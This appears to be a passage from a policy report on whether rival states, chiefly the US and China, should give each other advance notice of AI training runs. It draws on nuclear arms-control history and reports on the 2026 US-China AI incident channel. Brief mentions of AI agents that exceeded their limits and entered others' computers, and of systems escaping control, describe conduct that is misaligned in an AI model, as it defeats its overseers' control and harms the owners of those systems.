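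A rival that fears an AI project may be right, and in that case advance notice would confirm its fear. A training run also lasts for weeks or months in a fixed location, so the rival has time to act.

Advance notice could even give a rival new reasons to attack. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a foreign AI project would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attack. But an official notice is better evidence than most spies could provide, and the date of the run is a rough threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. However, a run would no longer look harmless once its own government had declared it a possible route to superintelligence.

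In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) raised a similar worry about informing a country's own leaders. He was discussing RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which examines what might tempt a state to attack a rival's project. Clark thought the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He wrote that the better policymakers understand what such AI could do, the more they may fear a rival who is building it, though most people would say that keeping them uninformed is crazy. A no-surprises rule would have the same effect on foreign leaders if each notice explained why the run mattered.

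Schmidt's 2024 wording is risky because a duty to announce only "something completely new" would identify the runs a rival would most want to stop. If developers announced every run above a compute threshold, most notices would concern ordinary commercial models, and no notice would single out a run as a target. The drawback is that the rival would also learn less from a routine notice about a run that does worry it.

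Arms control has always had this difficulty. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the country being watched, and the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives a simple example. To prove that it has not deployed a weapon at its bases, a state has to reveal where they are, which makes them possible targets in a later war.

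A notice can reduce the problem by leaving out exact locations. Under the 1988 launch agreement, a government announcing a missile launch from a submarine had to name only the quarter of the ocean it would come from. An AI notice could give the start date and rough size of a training run without listing the buildings involved, though satellites would probably find the largest ones anyway. It is more important to keep the location of the model's saved copies secret, because a developer that still has them can resume the run after an attack.

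### How a leading state might show restraint

A state could also try to lower n directly by giving its rivals less to fear from the finished system. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine how the United States could get its adversaries to believe a promise not to dominate them. They think it is unclear whether AI could ever give one country the power to dominate others, but a rival that believed AI could do so might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

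They identify two obstacles. First, a country's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would act with far more power, and a penalty that looks large now might be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich. Second, intentions change. Presidents and generals are replaced, and a government that sincerely wants nothing from its neighbours may reconsider once it could take anything it liked.

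Patell and Guest adapt a model from international relations in which one state is approaching a decisive advantage and its rival cannot tell whether that state is restrained or aggressive. Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 30, and dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state would pay up to 30 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 130, because it would avoid the war and could still dominate its rival later. The rival therefore cannot use money spent in advance to tell which kind of state it faces.

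Penalizing a state only if it breaks its promise works better, but here the penalty would have to be at least 100. The usual penalty, a damaged reputation, is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them.

Patell and Guest go through a range of practical measures, from ordinary diplomacy to machines that do not yet exist.

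| Method | What the United States would do | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and keep talking | Promises are cheap, though regular talks show whether intentions are changing |
| Rules for AI models | Write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave | Models do not always follow them, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training |
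| Limits built into chips | Stop models from acquiring certain threatening abilities | May need several years of development; general research skill could still produce weapons |
| Role of Congress | Require the president to consult it before a first strike | A short strike by machines might fall outside the law's definition of armed conflict |
| Secret weapons programmes | End the most secretive reporting exemptions for weapons developed with AI | May reveal that such weapons are coming |
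| Escrow | Place something valuable with a third party, and lose it by breaking the promise | Hard to make the loss large enough; a powerful state might take its property back |
| Active shields | Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | They would have to make up much of the arsenal, and either side might fool their sensors |
| Automatic degradation | Arrange for a first strike to disable important American systems | A false alarm could do the same |

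Secret weapons programmes raise the same dilemma about advance notice. Telling Congress more about AI weapons might reassure a foreign government about who controls them, but Patell and Guest warn that it could also suggest that new weapons are close, which would risk provoking the war the measure was meant to prevent.

Escrow is the most interesting of the speculative ideas, because the United States would lose something valuable if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips rather than money, because if money were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait for the refund before attacking. The chips would be kept in a country where Washington had little control. American companies would use them remotely, and the host country could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States would have to trust the host a great deal, and Patell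 and Guest consider it very unlikely that Washington would accept any of these last three measures today.

Governments would also have to reassure rivals about private companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A president's promise that left out private companies would not mean much to people who thought the same way.

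No single measure looks strong enough, and Patell and Guest hope that several together will be. Their case is better than it first appears, because a rival's fear depends on three separate beliefs: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, and that it would use it to dominate others. If the rival gives each belief a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it sees about a 34% chance of being dominated. If war would do the rival 30 units of harm and domination would do 100, it would attack when that chance was above 30%. Reducing only the last belief from 70% to 60% would lower the chance to 29%, just low enough for the rival to wait. Modest reassurance can therefore sway an undecided rival, but it would do almost nothing to sway one that was already sure of all three beliefs.

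### An agreement before deployment

Rivals could also negotiate over the system before anyone used it. Suppose a government has strong evidence that another country will be able to deploy a decisive AI system within two years. The government could accept this, threaten to stop the deployment, or seek an agreement on when and how the other country may deploy the system.

Such an agreement would need two main terms. The country would not deploy the system until it had proved the system was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the goals its makers intended. The countries would also agree on what those goals could be. Alignment should be the easier term to accept in principle, since hardly anyone would gain from a system nobody controlled, but researchers do not yet know what would count as proof. Medical research and clean energy should be easy goals to agree on, but the others would not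 accept spreading one country's ideology. Many uses fall in between. Physics research could lead to new weapons as well as new energy sources, and a system for preventing global catastrophes might need to monitor and interfere with every country.

Each side would then need some assurance that the other was keeping its word. Inspectors might look at training data, and governments might give advance notice of large experiments and training runs. Governments could also adapt the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, so that certain computations could start only with both countries' permission. A single international project would let everyone see the work, though governments would probably accept monitoring of their separate national projects more readily. Under any of these arrangements, advance notice would be much less dangerous than notice given without an agreement, because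 the rival would already have a say in what happened next.

The proposal depends on demanding assumptions. It treats states, not companies, as the main developers, and it works best if one decisive system appears fairly suddenly. If AI improves in many small steps and companies release models constantly, there may be no clear moment before deployment to hold the talks. The worried government also has to know what its rival is doing. American intelligence overestimated the Soviet Union's missile force in the late 1950s and failed to discover its vast biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s.

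Even with good information, two years is a short time to negotiate an agreement. The test-ban talks took almost five years to produce even a partial ban. The leading country would also need a reason to accept limits on the advantage it was about to gain. Fear of losing control of its own system might be enough. Otherwise, the most likely reason is that its rivals might attack if it refused, so the agreement would still depend partly on the threats it was supposed to replace.

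### A finding that is hard to share

In late 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to disclose about discoveries that any rival would have liked to know about. Each had found, while testing unreleased models, that some of the cryptography used on the internet has weaknesses. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

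The government had issued its own warning three days earlier. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, but did not say which current systems were affected or exactly what the companies had found. Beijing could read the warning too, and learned that American AI had found something serious and what to do about it, but very little about the discovery itself.

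A fuller notice to Beijing would have helped China protect its own networks, but it would also have helped Chinese intelligence attack foreign networks that had not yet switched. If Washington had said nothing and China had later learned that it knew about the weaknesses, China might have suspected American agencies of using them all along. The public warning leaves some of this suspicion in place because it gives no dates, so nobody outside the government can tell how long officials have known.

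Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret military capability when it can be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. An adversary can counter the exploitation of a cryptographic flaw by adopting different cryptography, so a government that hoped to exploit such a flaw would have good reason to hide it. A government that mainly wanted to protect its own networks could publicise the remedy, as the NSA did.

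Secrecy, however, can only last for a limited time. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure, especially where people need time to assess a discovery and prepare defences. But she argues against slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her point about borders does not depend on it. The weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI found them separately.

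If foreign researchers had, for illustration, a 10% chance each month of finding the same weaknesses, they would have a 47% chance of finding them within six months and a 72% chance within a year. At any steady rate, secrecy protects less as time passes. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones sooner. Once most other important networks have moved too, a detailed notice to China would give away much less.

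## How else does AI differ from nuclear weapons?

Many critics of the nuclear comparison are responding to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, or of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised never to acquire the bomb. Giving advance notice is much less demanding for governments, so an objection can defeat those proposals and hardly apply to a no-surprises rule.

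Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that AI writers often confuse. The IAEA checks that a country is not diverting civilian material to weapons, while partners in an arms control agreement check each other's compliance. Schmidt's rule falls under the second kind because it is a promise between rivals.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The works repeatedly cite the same differences: AI is software, it changes fast, private companies lead its development, and the world has not agreed on how dangerous it is. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, because most of its uses do not require the two technologies to be alike. Some works borrow the vocabulary of deterrence, and others study what failed. A few cite the radical plans of the 1940s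 to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. This is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weaker reason to copy from it. The review also included only works that set out to draw lessons for AI, so it presumably drew on researchers who already thought the comparison worthwhile.

### Who decides, and what happens after release

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) examines three parts of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons that she thinks other writers have neglected: who has authority over the technology, what safety means, and the talk of a new Manhattan Project.

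Gibbons finds the comparison partly right on authority. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also individually make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the nuclear case rightly draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide.

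A launch order kills people directly, whereas releasing an AI model may harm nobody until someone uses it to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. In "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", a Foreign Affairs essay that Gibbons quotes, Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

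A notice of a model's release can cover less than a notice of a missile test. A test missile flies once and comes down, so the launch notice covers the whole event, but people go on using a model after its release. The best reply is that a launch notice doesn't cover the later use of the weapon either. It covers only the test, and a notice about a model could likewise cover only the release.

### What "safety" means in each field

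People who handle nuclear weapons use "safety" mainly to mean preventing accidental explosions. Since 1968, American designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. They treat theft separately, as a matter of security. People in AI use "safety" for nearly everything that could go wrong, including bad advice, misuse by terrorists and a model that escapes its developer's control.

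The standards of proof differ as well. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military AI should meet the same established risk thresholds as other defence and safety-critical systems, and warns of a race to the bottom in how the United States evaluates models for national security. Hatz reviewed a proposal to borrow "affirmative safety" from nuclear regulation, which would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set beforehand. Nobody can yet calculate a one-in-a-million risk figure for a frontier model, whose behaviour depends on who is using it and for what.

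A government would therefore tell its rival very little by calling a coming training run "safe." It would do better to state facts that both governments would understand the same way, such as whether the developer will switch off safeguards or connect the model to the internet.

### The wrong Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in its 2024 report to Congress. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misdirecting policy, and that the American government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

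The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort with one customer and one product. AI companies sell to the public, compete with each other, and already spend more. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* compares the Manhattan Project's cost, around $30 billion in today's money, with the $100 billion to $500 billion that investors promised for Stargate, a data centre venture.

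Even so, the Manhattan Project shows what happens when rivals know too little about each other. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany had given up on a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944, and by then the American project had its own momentum. Notice from Berlin that it had given up would not have helped, because nobody in Washington would have believed it.

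The Manhattan Project also led to an early attempt to notify a rival. On 24 July 1945, eight days after the first test explosion, Harry Truman mentioned to Joseph Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say that it was atomic. Stalin, whose spies had been reporting on the project for years, showed little interest and soon sped up his own programme. Truman's remark came after the test, and Stalin already knew more than it revealed. A notice that a country was training "something completely new" in AI could easily be as useless.

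### Civilian value, copies and many developers

Governments can draw a fairly hard line between peaceful and military nuclear work. Making a bomb requires either highly enriched uranium or plutonium separated from spent fuel, and a country can run power stations without producing either. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that this line supports American nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, and that AI has no equivalent. A model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

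Michael Horowitz, who helped devise the autonomous incidents agreement, and Lauren Kahn make a similar objection in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers. They consider AI a general-purpose technology, too different from nuclear technology for policy to start from the comparison. Horowitz evidently sees no contradiction in rejecting non-proliferation as a model while favouring notices between militaries.

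A notice rule doesn't have to separate civilian from military work. The Norwegian rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995 was studying the northern lights, and the Hague Code covers space rockets as well as missiles because the two look alike in flight. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as making reservoirs and putting out gas-well fires. A 1976 treaty with the United States included notice rules for such explosions, though it took effect only after the explosions had ended. The drawback for AI is that a rule covering both civilian and military work would apply mostly to commercial products.

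Copying is a more serious problem. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed, but anyone who has a model's weights can send them abroad in a file. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights themselves, so no one has to steal them. According to Klyman and Piliero, many models only one generation behind the best were already free to download in 2024, and users could cheaply remove their safeguards with further training.

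A state that test-fires a missile keeps control of its other missiles, but a state that announces an AI training run can lose control of the resulting model. If China announced a training run and the developer then published the weights, a company in a third country could retrain the model for hacking within weeks. China's notice would have been honest, but it would not describe the new version or its owner, and the retraining would probably use too little computation to require a second notice.

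The best reply is that the most capable models appear first in a few places and spread afterwards, because they need far more computation to create than to modify. Other governments would learn from a notice of the original training run that a more capable family of models might be coming, even if they could not tell who would end up with it.

Having many developers also creates many chances to miss a notice. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. If each of 51 notices had a 95% chance of being sent correctly, the chance that all of them would be sent correctly is 0.95^51, or about 7%. With ten notices, it would be about 60%. A rule that covered only the few largest training runs would therefore be much more dependable than one that covered every notable model.

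Space law offers a possible model for governing private AI developers. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments are responsible for what their companies do in space, which gives them a reason to supervise private launches. A similar rule for AI would help close the gap between what companies know and what governments can report. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, go further and argue that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks, and harder, as it was with nuclear weapons.

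### Progress without a Hiroshima

The bombings of August 1945 showed everyone that nuclear weapons worked. AI's progress has shown up in a series of products and test scores, and people still disagree about which of them mattered. Hatz finds that the lack of a shared shock like Hiroshima is one of the most common objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University, instead compares AI to nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. It warns that equating AI with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

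Hiroshima did less for cooperation than this objection implies. The shock opened a debate, and in 1946 the American government proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that an international body own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The two countries did not promise each other any notice of missile launches until 1971, 26 years after Hiroshima, and they set up the hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Leaders' fear and their experience of near misses seem to have mattered more than the bombing itself.

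That is somewhat encouraging for AI, since governments could learn from incidents far short of a catastrophe. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* argues that they must not wait for destruction before acting. But gradual progress still makes a notice rule harder to write, because each improvement may look too small to announce. A missile test is a distinct event that a government can announce, even if the missile has improved slowly.

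Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, distrusts the comparison for another reason. He argues that people compare AI to the nuclear arms race when they are uncertain, and find the comparison comforting because they know the world survived. The Cold War is only one case, and luck may explain part of its outcome. The world's survival is therefore not proof that notices worked, though this is hardly a reason not to send them.

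### What would the first to arrive gain?

Klyman and Piliero think that advantages in AI may not level off as nuclear advantages did. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but its monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. Once both sides had secure second-strike forces, extra warheads added little. Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991", in which AI gives the United States and its allies a permanent version of the lead they had when the Soviet Union fell. AI Frontiers calls this a mirage and argues that a race would leave the United States less secure.

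Nuclear weapons may limit what the winner of an AI race could take. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, even very advanced AI would probably be unable to disarm a nuclear power. Better sensors would still have to pick out a submarine's engine noise through churning seawater, and nobody can hack directly into weapons that are not on a network, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. But nuclear deterrence has never ended coercion or intense competition between states, as Sam Winter-Levy said in an interview with the organisation 80,000 Hours. A country with much better AI could gain a great deal without disabling its rival's arsenal.

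If being first is worth so much, notices may speed up the race. The announcement of an American missile test gives China no reason to fire a missile sooner, but a Chinese company that learned of a huge American training run might start its own early or cut short its evaluations. In one model that Hatz describes, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which is worrying now that Schmidt puts China only six months behind.

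Secrecy can also speed up a race, as it did when fear of a German bomb hastened the American bomb project. Notice of a training run would reassure a competitor if the run was smaller than it had expected, but not if it was larger.

### What the two cases have in common

A few people can still make most of the important decisions about frontier AI, as a few people could about nuclear weapons. They lead perhaps a dozen companies and two governments, so agreement on a notice would require far fewer signatures than a rule for all software. The hardware is also concentrated. Klyman and Piliero compare AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because bombs and large models both require scarce equipment, and estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

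Rivals have also helped each other avoid accidents. American engineers developed permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, and the United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union because it would be safer if Soviet weapons had them too. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an equivalent for AI. However, sharing such technology is far harder than giving notice. Research on nuclear cooperation that Hatz reviewed finds that sharing complicated safety technology requires close technical work and a lot of trust, since each side may expose secrets.

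The Soviet Union and the United States reached many agreements while each prepared to destroy the other, so distrust alone does not rule out a notice rule. Conditions for agreement have worsened since. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AI as capable as people. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that the treaties of the superpower era could return even for nuclear weapons, now that there are three nuclear "peers". It is more hopeful about AI, because concern about the technology has already led to modest cooperation on nuclear risks outside the old treaty formats. A notice would suit such informal cooperation.

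### Does loss of control unite rivals?

An AI system that escaped control would threaten its own makers as well as their rivals. A Soviet leader could worry about American missiles striking Moscow, but he did not expect Soviet missiles to do so on their own. In principle, this difference gives AI rivals a stronger common interest than nuclear rivals had, because even the side that expects to win has a reason to slow down.

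Suppose that winning a race to superintelligence is worth 10 to a country, a rival's victory costs it 10, and a loss of control costs both countries 90. If one country races, there is a 15% chance of losing control. If both race, they hurry more and the chance is 20%, with each equally likely to win otherwise. The first country's average results would be:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
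| First country holds back | 0 | −22 |
| First country races | −5 | −18 |

Each country would rather match the other, whether that means holding back or racing. Their situation is much like that of Schelling's householder and burglar, who would both prefer that nobody shoot but may still do so. The danger to both sides makes restraint possible, but only if each expects it of the other. A notice could support that expectation if it reported that a developer had postponed a training run or kept it small. A notice that a rival had started racing would push the country that received it to race as well.

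The example also assumes that both governments believe in the danger. If the rival thought the chance of losing control by racing alone was only 5%, it would expect to gain 5 and would go ahead. The first country would then do better to follow. No Soviet or American leader needed persuading that a nuclear explosion could destroy a city, but many people still doubt that AI could escape control on a catastrophic scale. So for now the common interest is weaker in practice than the nuclear one, though it could become stronger. Hatz describes a similar argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers saw that both were vulnerable.

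### What the navies agreed in 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other, cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the aircraft carrier Essex. Neither government wanted a war over such an encounter, but a nervous captain could have started shooting.

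The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two countries signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, did much more than require the warnings to mariners described earlier:

- Ships that follow the other side's vessels must keep far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Captains use agreed signals to show what they are about to do.
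- The two navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés.
- Officers from both sides meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

Klyman and Piliero recommend the naval agreement as a model for AI because it restricts behaviour, not technology, so it does not become obsolete when a navy buys better ships. They suggest adapting its advance warnings to cover dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. The warnings are a poor fit for training runs, because naval warnings help people nearby avoid danger, and a training run endangers nobody nearby unless its agents escape.

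The rest of the agreement fits the hacking incidents of 2026 much better. A launch notice is useful only for a planned event, but the naval rules also cover chance encounters and set out what both sides should do when one goes wrong. Developers could likewise have their agents identify themselves and stop when they reach a stranger's computer, and could give its owner someone to contact. Engineers from both countries could meet each year to review the incidents, including those whose cause they disagreed about. Naval officers had an advantage in such meetings because they understood each other's work and could complain in private.

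The 1972 rules apply to the high seas, where both navies have a right to be. They did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988, because the Americans claimed a right to pass through waters that Moscow considered closed to them. The internet has no equivalent of the high seas. Every computer belongs to somebody and sits in some country, so an agent that enters a foreign network without permission has already trespassed.

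The navies could also order their captains to follow the rules and punish those who didn't. An AI developer can put the same rules in an agent's instructions, but agents in 2026 repeatedly exceeded their limits.

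## What have the United States and China agreed to tell each other?

The United States and China have agreed to set up a line for telling each other about AI incidents. The agreement came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, and one sentence of it covers incidents. Neither government has publicly promised advance notice of a training run, an evaluation, a model release or a military exercise.

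### From nuclear weapons to AI incidents

Officials from the two countries first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, called the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said the diplomats had not prepared and that each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda.

That November, Joe Biden and Xi did agree on one principle, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It doesn't require either government to report anything, and neither can easily check what the other's command systems do. It also covers only the final decision, so a president could still order a launch because software had misinterpreted radar data. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the principle an important point of agreement, according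 to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). She also sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

Donald Trump and Xi said in Beijing in May 2026 that official talks on AI would resume. The United States proposed a warning system on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), the proposal was for a dialogue through which each side would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency". *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, is mostly about trade and does not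 mention warnings.

The state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel. China's Foreign Ministry published its own list of results the next day.

### The White House and Chinese texts

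The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
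| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

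The most obvious difference is the name of the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese ministry, however, wrote "AI" throughout. The two governments probably mean the same thing, since Washington now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. But most people take superintelligence to mean AI far more capable than humans, which would exclude nearly every incident so far. A government could use that narrower meaning to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model.

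More importantly, neither text obliges the two governments to use the channel they agreed to establish.

The AI agreement is seventh on the Chinese list of eight. Below the list, the ministry adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stable relations depend on more than the two leaders' friendship.

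### What has happened since September

On 10 November Bessent spoke at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said the two governments were still setting up a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents. He also expected the November talks to cover how to check advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of important decisions. EconoTimes notes that the Chinese summary of the September agreement mentions neither subject.

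A week later the governments had still not announced a date for the talks. On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The report is weak evidence of a new commitment, because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and "minimum guardrails" could mean almost anything.

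The next day Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is right, the 2024 principle now extends well beyond nuclear weapons, but it still doesn't require either side to tell the other anything.

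It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counted as the promised November exchange or whether officials held a separate one. It is also unclear whether the incident channel works yet.

Other disputes between the two countries could easily delay the AI channel. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China just before the meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits could strain the détente. Disagreement over missile defence did similar damage to the American-Russian plan for a joint warning centre. The AI channel would have a better chance if the two governments kept it separate from their dispute over chips.

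### What Chinese officials say they want

Chinese officials have said much more about human control and common rules than about warnings. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi says the leaders agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. In October he called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xinhua's brief announcement of the deal, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), has one sentence on the incident channel.

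Other officials have stressed the military danger. Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a United Nations meeting in June that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. China also objects to American chip controls, arguing that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

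Only weeks before the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI dangers, each government had treated talk of such dangers as a trick by the other side. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on the September deal, Chinese leaders and state media at first dismissed warnings from Anthropic's Dario Amodei as fearmongering meant to help the United States. Trump dismissed similar warnings as a conspiracy to help China.

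EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. An incident line between the two capitals suits both positions fairly well, because it is a form of coordination that doesn't restrict anyone's AI.

### How far is this a no-surprises rule?

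Schmidt wanted a country to tell its rival before it trained something completely new. No public text from the September agreement or its follow-up requires that. Even if the channel had been working in November, Washington would have had no duty to tell Beijing about the training run that Anthropic planned for January.

The channel is for incident notices. The 1971 accidents agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required both incident notices and advance notice of some missile launches. The AI agreement has nothing like the launch notices and only loosely matches the duty to report incidents. In the 1971 text, the parties "undertake to notify each other immediately", while in the AI texts the United States and China promise only a channel.

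Lonergan, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, therefore judges the deal as a confidence-building measure and not as arms control. It doesn't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and it has no provisions for enforcement or verification. She thinks both governments want the military advantages of AI, such as faster intelligence and better targeting, but worry about what it could do to decisions about nuclear weapons. A measure that makes accidents less dangerous without slowing either country down is attractive to both.

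Pre-release checks, which Bessent hoped to discuss in November, are the closest item to prior notice on the public agenda. If the two governments exchanged the results, each would learn something about the other's new models before the public did. But Bessent proposed discussing how to assess models, and the two countries could agree on a method without telling each other when they used it.

### What counts as an incident?

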